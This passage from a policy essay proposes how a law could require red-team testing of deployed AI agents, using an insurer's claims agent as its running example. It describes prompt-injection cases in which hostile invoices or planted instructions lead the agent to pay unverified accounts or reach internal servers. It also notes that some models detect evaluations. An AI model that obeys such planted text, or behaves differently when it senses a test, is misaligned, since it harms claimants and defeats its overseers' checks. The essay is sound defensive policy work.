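The insurer falls in the last row because nobody can take back a leaked medical report. The furniture maker would probably have no duty, even though a theft could ruin it, much as no law makes it lock its own warehouse. The first row still carries some risk because, as Hayum and colleagues note, careless or malicious staff can bring hostile text into a trusted environment.

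Small companies in the second and third rows would need help. A platform could test its standard setup and share the results, so that a small customer would only have to test what it had changed. CCIA and TechNet want the government to support open-source testing tools, which CCIA expects to help smaller companies in particular. Free tools would make the tests cheaper to run, but companies would still have to pay someone who can interpret the results.

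Extending an existing testing duty would take less work than creating a new one. If the insurer is in the EU, it may already have to run yearly tests under DORA, and regulators could specify what those tests must cover for agents. This would fit the advice CAISI received. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting to agents.

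### What counts as the tested system

If the law doesn't define the system to be tested, the insurer could test only the rented model in a chat window. Mallah wants tests to reproduce the full production environment, with every tool and connection, and to plant an instruction in each source the agent reads. For the insurer, that means testing the model and its instructions, the three tools, the permissions behind them, the network rules, the document store and the screen on which staff approve large payments.

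A complete copy is expensive, and the insurer can't copy the bank's systems. The law could allow stand-ins if the insurer lists how they differ from the originals and explains why each difference doesn't matter. The copy also has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't treat it as a test. Mallah cites evidence that some models detect evaluations, and placeholder claimant names such as "Test User" would make that easy.

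An auditor must be able to tell whether the insurer tested the system it runs. Mallah proposes a compulsory list of an agent's components, with the origin, version and known vulnerabilities of each. For an audit, the list should also record what each credential permits and who can write to each document source, because two agents with identical software can differ greatly in both.

### Required subjects

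Testers who can choose what to test may choose what is easy. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The law should therefore list what every test must cover. It can describe the items on that list by their effects, which change more slowly than attack methods.

| Subject | What the insurer's testers try to find out | What counts as a failure |
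|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Whether text in a claim or a false entry in the store can redirect a payment | Money goes to an unverified account |
| SSRF | Whether the web reader can reach internal systems | An internal test server records its request |
| Disclosure | Whether the agent reveals secrets | A credential appears in an answer |
| Retrieval isolation | Whether one claimant can obtain another's file | A marker from one test claimant's file reaches another |

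If the agent revealed a list of its tools, testers would report it but not count it as a failure, because the list alone often adds little risk.

Any fixed list of tests encourages box-ticking, so the law could require testers to spend part of their time, perhaps a quarter, on attacks they choose themselves. For example, they might notice that the insurer's agent emails claimants and try to make it send them a thief's phone number.

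The wording of the testers' instructions also matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and the team ran every attack against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very specifically than when the level of detail was in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm.

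The attacker was a language model trying to elicit harmful text, so people attacking an agent's tools may respond differently. But a phrase like "tool misuse" is neither very broad nor very specific, and testers who copied the law's headings might do worse than they could. They should turn each heading into a concrete goal, such as getting the agent to pay a particular test account. The report should include the testers' instructions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they found nothing because the agent was secure or because their instructions were too narrow.

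### Who tests, and for how long

Mallah argues that self-assessment is not enough and that assessors should have no commercial interest in the system's deployment. Outside testers have commercial interests too. A testing company that reports many failures may not be hired again, and testing companies also gain from strict rules. Drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank specifications for top-tier red teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security in *AI Security Priorities*. Three of them disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming. The recommendation may well be right, but regulators shouldn't leave testing companies to define a competent test.

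A company's own staff cost less than outside testers and know its systems better. They seem adequate for agents whose mistakes the company can reverse, as long as the testers didn't build the agent. For the insurer's agent, the law should require an outside team with access to the logs and configuration.

The red team needs someone who can attack models and someone who can attack web applications and cloud networks. Years of experience are a poor measure of skill at attacking models because the work is so new. A regulator could instead hide a few known weaknesses in a practice system and license the teams that find them. Repeating the test occasionally would also reveal testers who had become lenient.

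The exercises that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. A thirty-minute exercise would satisfy a law that sets no minimum length. A minimum set in working days would rule out exercises that short, though it wouldn't guarantee quality.

### Attempts, evidence and the pass mark

Hayum and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences with reported attack success rates near zero in tests using fixed attacks. If the law accepted a fixed set of attacks, companies would buy models that resist that set. The law should require testers to adapt their attacks to the agent's responses, and also to run a saved set of attacks so that results can be compared from year to year.

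The number of red-team attempts should match how often real attackers can try. Any of the insurer's claimants can send a hostile invoice, so a few hundred varied attempts seem a sensible minimum.

A maximum attack success rate would be easy to audit as a pass mark but also easy to cheat, because weak attacks lower the rate. It would also hold the insurer responsible for a number that depends largely on someone else's model. It seems better to treat the model and the surrounding software differently. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary, many respondents to CAISI reject the model's own refusal as a control and want at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules.

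Suppose hostile invoices lead the insurer's model to request a wrong payment in 2% of attempts, but the payment software rejects every request to pay an unverified account. The insurer should report the 2% and pass. If the software accepts even one such request, the insurer should fail, however rarely the model makes such requests. The testers should therefore test the software directly as well as through the model.

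The law also has to say what evidence a test result needs. A claim that an attack succeeded should rest on a record the agent could not have written, such as one kept by the payment system. For a failed attack, the log should show that the agent read the hostile text. If the document store never returned a planted invoice, for example, the attempt can't show whether the model would have obeyed it.

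Companies would have to keep these records until the next full test. Hayum and colleagues suggest a minimum of perhaps 30 days for data about agents' behaviour, which may be long enough to investigate incidents but not to compare yearly tests. If the insurer tested with invented claimants, it could keep the test logs longer without storing anyone's medical details.

### When to test again

The law can match the scope of each retest to the change that prompted it. A yearly test is easy to schedule but could leave a new tool untested for eleven months. A full test after every change would be thorough, but few companies could afford it.

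A new tool, a wider permission, a new document source or a new network route changes what an attacker can achieve, so the insurer should test the affected part before putting it into use. A model update mainly changes how often attacks work, so the insurer could rerun its saved attacks within a few days. If the success rate rises by more than chance would explain, the insurer should commission new adaptive attacks. A fall is weaker evidence of a change in security than a rise would be, because the provider may have trained the new model against similar attacks.

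The insurer can't respond to an update it doesn't know about. The law would therefore have to require providers to identify each version and give notice before replacing it, or require deployers to choose models whose version they can keep fixed. When a provider has to change a safeguard urgently, same-day notice would have to suffice.

A real incident should also trigger a retest. The law needs to define "incident" carefully, because Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the insurer's agent uses its own valid credentials to pay a thief, the law should count that as an incident even though nobody has broken into anything.

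Mallah warns that guidelines written for today's systems will be out of date by the time they take effect. To limit this, lawmakers can put the required results and the triggers in the statute and leave attack methods, the number of attempts and tools to guidance that a regulator updates. The guidance could expire unless renewed, as Syed's security proposal for MCP did after six months. Yearly expiry would force a review, but a slow regulator could leave companies with no guidance.

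The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox could help a regulator learn which tests work before making them compulsory, but it would not protect claimants whose insurer does not take part.

### Repairs

The insurer can't retrain the model it rents, and even the provider may struggle to fix a weakness in it. Hayum and colleagues explain that nobody can patch a weakness in a model as precisely as a line of code, or easily confirm that it is gone. A duty to eliminate every successful attack would therefore be impossible to meet.

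The insurer can always reduce the harm by switching off the payment tool, lowering the $5,000 limit, or having staff approve each new account. A workable law would set a short deadline for containing a serious weakness, perhaps three days, and a longer one for a lasting repair, perhaps 90 days. If the repair has to come from a supplier that misses the deadline, the insurer would keep the restriction in place. This would make the agent less useful to the insurer, but it would also give suppliers a reason to hurry, because their customers would be running a restricted product.

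Human approval should count as containment only if it works. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and shows a person only three of them, and they call this arrangement an illusion of oversight. To check whether approval works, the testers should try to get a bad payment past the staff who approve payments.

The rules must make a specific party responsible for each repair. Feffer and colleagues' questions for red-team exercises include who will carry out each repair and how anyone will check that it worked. A law could copy Syed's division of work for MCP, in which server developers validate addresses and limit what each tool can reach, while the operators who deploy the servers restrict outgoing traffic, grant few privileges and monitor tool calls. If the web reader accepts internal addresses, its developer should fix the check, but the insurer, as the operator, should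 already have blocked traffic to them.

### Who sees the report

Publishing full reports would let customers compare insurers, but it would also show thieves unfixed weaknesses. CCIA warns that compulsory public disclosure could give attackers a roadmap. If the reports were completely secret, nobody outside could tell a serious test from a token one. Voluntary practice offers little guidance, since Feffer and colleagues found that only three of the six exercises they studied had published examples of the harmful behaviour uncovered.

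The insurer's board and its regulator need the test's findings, the repair plan and the testers' instructions. A supplier needs the details of any flaw in its own product. The public could get a short statement saying when the test took place, who carried it out, which subjects it covered and whether any repair is overdue.

A regulator that collected every insurer's full report would become an attractive target. Instead, the regulator could inspect the exact attack texts at the insurer's or the tester's office and keep only the summary.

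Insurers that use the same platform would also benefit from warning one another, but as competitors they may worry about antitrust law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants an antitrust safe harbour (legal protection on stated conditions) for companies that work together on AI safety and security. It also wants the US government to update a 2014 policy on sharing cyber-threat information to cover patterns of indirect prompt injection.

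### Permission to test and protection for testers

If the model provider, the cloud company or the bank refuses permission, the law could require the insurer to run a test that its contracts forbid. The model provider's automated safeguards might also suspend the insurer's account in response to the testers' hostile text, which would stop the claims agent as well as the test.

A compromise between leaving test access to contracts and granting a general right to attack suppliers would require suppliers of covered agents to offer either a test environment or reasonable terms for testing the customer's own account. Contracts alone would work for a large bank, but a mid-sized insurer has little power to negotiate with a cloud company. A general right to attack suppliers would go too far, because a careless test could affect their other customers. Suppliers of free, open-source tools shouldn't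 have to offer test access, since customers can run their own copies.

Testers face personal risk because computer-misuse laws generally depend on authorisation, and an agent may access systems that nobody authorised it to access. If a planted instruction leads the insurer's web reader into a stranger's server, the tester could be accused of a crime. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop the server's owner from suing.

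A statutory safe harbour could protect testers from prosecution and lawsuits if they kept to a written scope, limited where the agent could send requests, took no more data than they needed to prove a finding, and stopped and told the owner as soon as the agent went outside that scope. It should not cover recklessness. The owner of a damaged server should still be able to recover the cost of the damage from the insurer, which chose to run the test and can insure against that cost.

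The protection also has to cover what testers do with a flaw they find. Suppose the insurer's web reader is an open-source tool that thousands of companies use, and the testers discover that it accepts internal addresses. The insurer may want the flaw kept secret, and its contract with the testers probably requires that. The law should let the testers tell the tool's maintainers privately, without naming the insurer, even if the contract forbids it. If the maintainers don't respond within a fixed period, the testers could report the flaw to a public cybersecurity agency, which can warn other users without publishing the attack.

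Staff who report weaknesses need similar protection. Crovitz and colleagues propose that Congress ban retaliation against whistleblowers who report security vulnerabilities at AI developers, citing reports that these developers use very restrictive confidentiality agreements. The same reasoning applies to an employee of the insurer who knows the team tested a safer copy than the one in use.

### A vague clause and a precise one

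*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades laws on five levels, from those that don't mention red teaming to those that specify methods and scenarios. A requirement to "conduct red teaming annually" would rank low because it makes red teaming compulsory without defining it. The table compares it with a more precise clause for the insurer. Both clauses are illustrations, not text from any law, and a regulator would need to adjust the numbers with experience.

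| Matter | "Conduct red teaming annually" | A clause precise enough to audit |
|---|---|---|
| System | Unstated | The agent with the tools, permissions, network rules and document access it has in use, as listed in an inventory |
| Subjects | Unstated | Unauthorised payments, requests to internal systems, disclosure of credentials and disclosure of one claimant's records to another |
| Testers | Anyone | A licensed outside team with access to logs, for at least 15 working days in total |
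| Attempts | One would do | At least 300 adaptive attempts on payments and 300 on records, using varied attacks; a direct check of every payment limit and network barrier |
| Evidence | Unstated | For each success, a record the agent can't alter; for each failure, proof that the agent read the hostile text |
| Retest | Next year | Before a new tool, permission or document source goes into use; within 7 days of a model update |
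| Repair | None | Contain serious weaknesses within 3 days; repair them within 90 or keep the restriction |
| Report | None | Full report to the regulator; relevant flaws to suppliers; short public statement |

Under the vague clause, the insurer could hire a consultant in February to spend an afternoon typing hostile questions into the agent's chat window. The consultant finds nothing, and the insurer has complied. In April the insurer connects the agent to a new store of medical reports, and in June the provider replaces the model. The law requires nothing more until the following year, and an inspector could ask only whether a test took place.

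Under the precise clause, the insurer would have to test access to the medical reports before connecting them. If the testers found that a claimant could retrieve a stranger's report because the store identifies claimants by surname, the insurer would keep the store disconnected until it had fixed the check and the testers had retested it. In June it would rerun its saved attacks on the new model. An inspector could compare the inventory with the running system, choose a few attempts from the log and check them against the payment software's records.

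The insurer could still game the precise clause, for example by having testers send 300 slight variations of one weak attack. To notice this, the inspector would have to read some of the attacks, so the regulator would need staff who can recognise a weak one.
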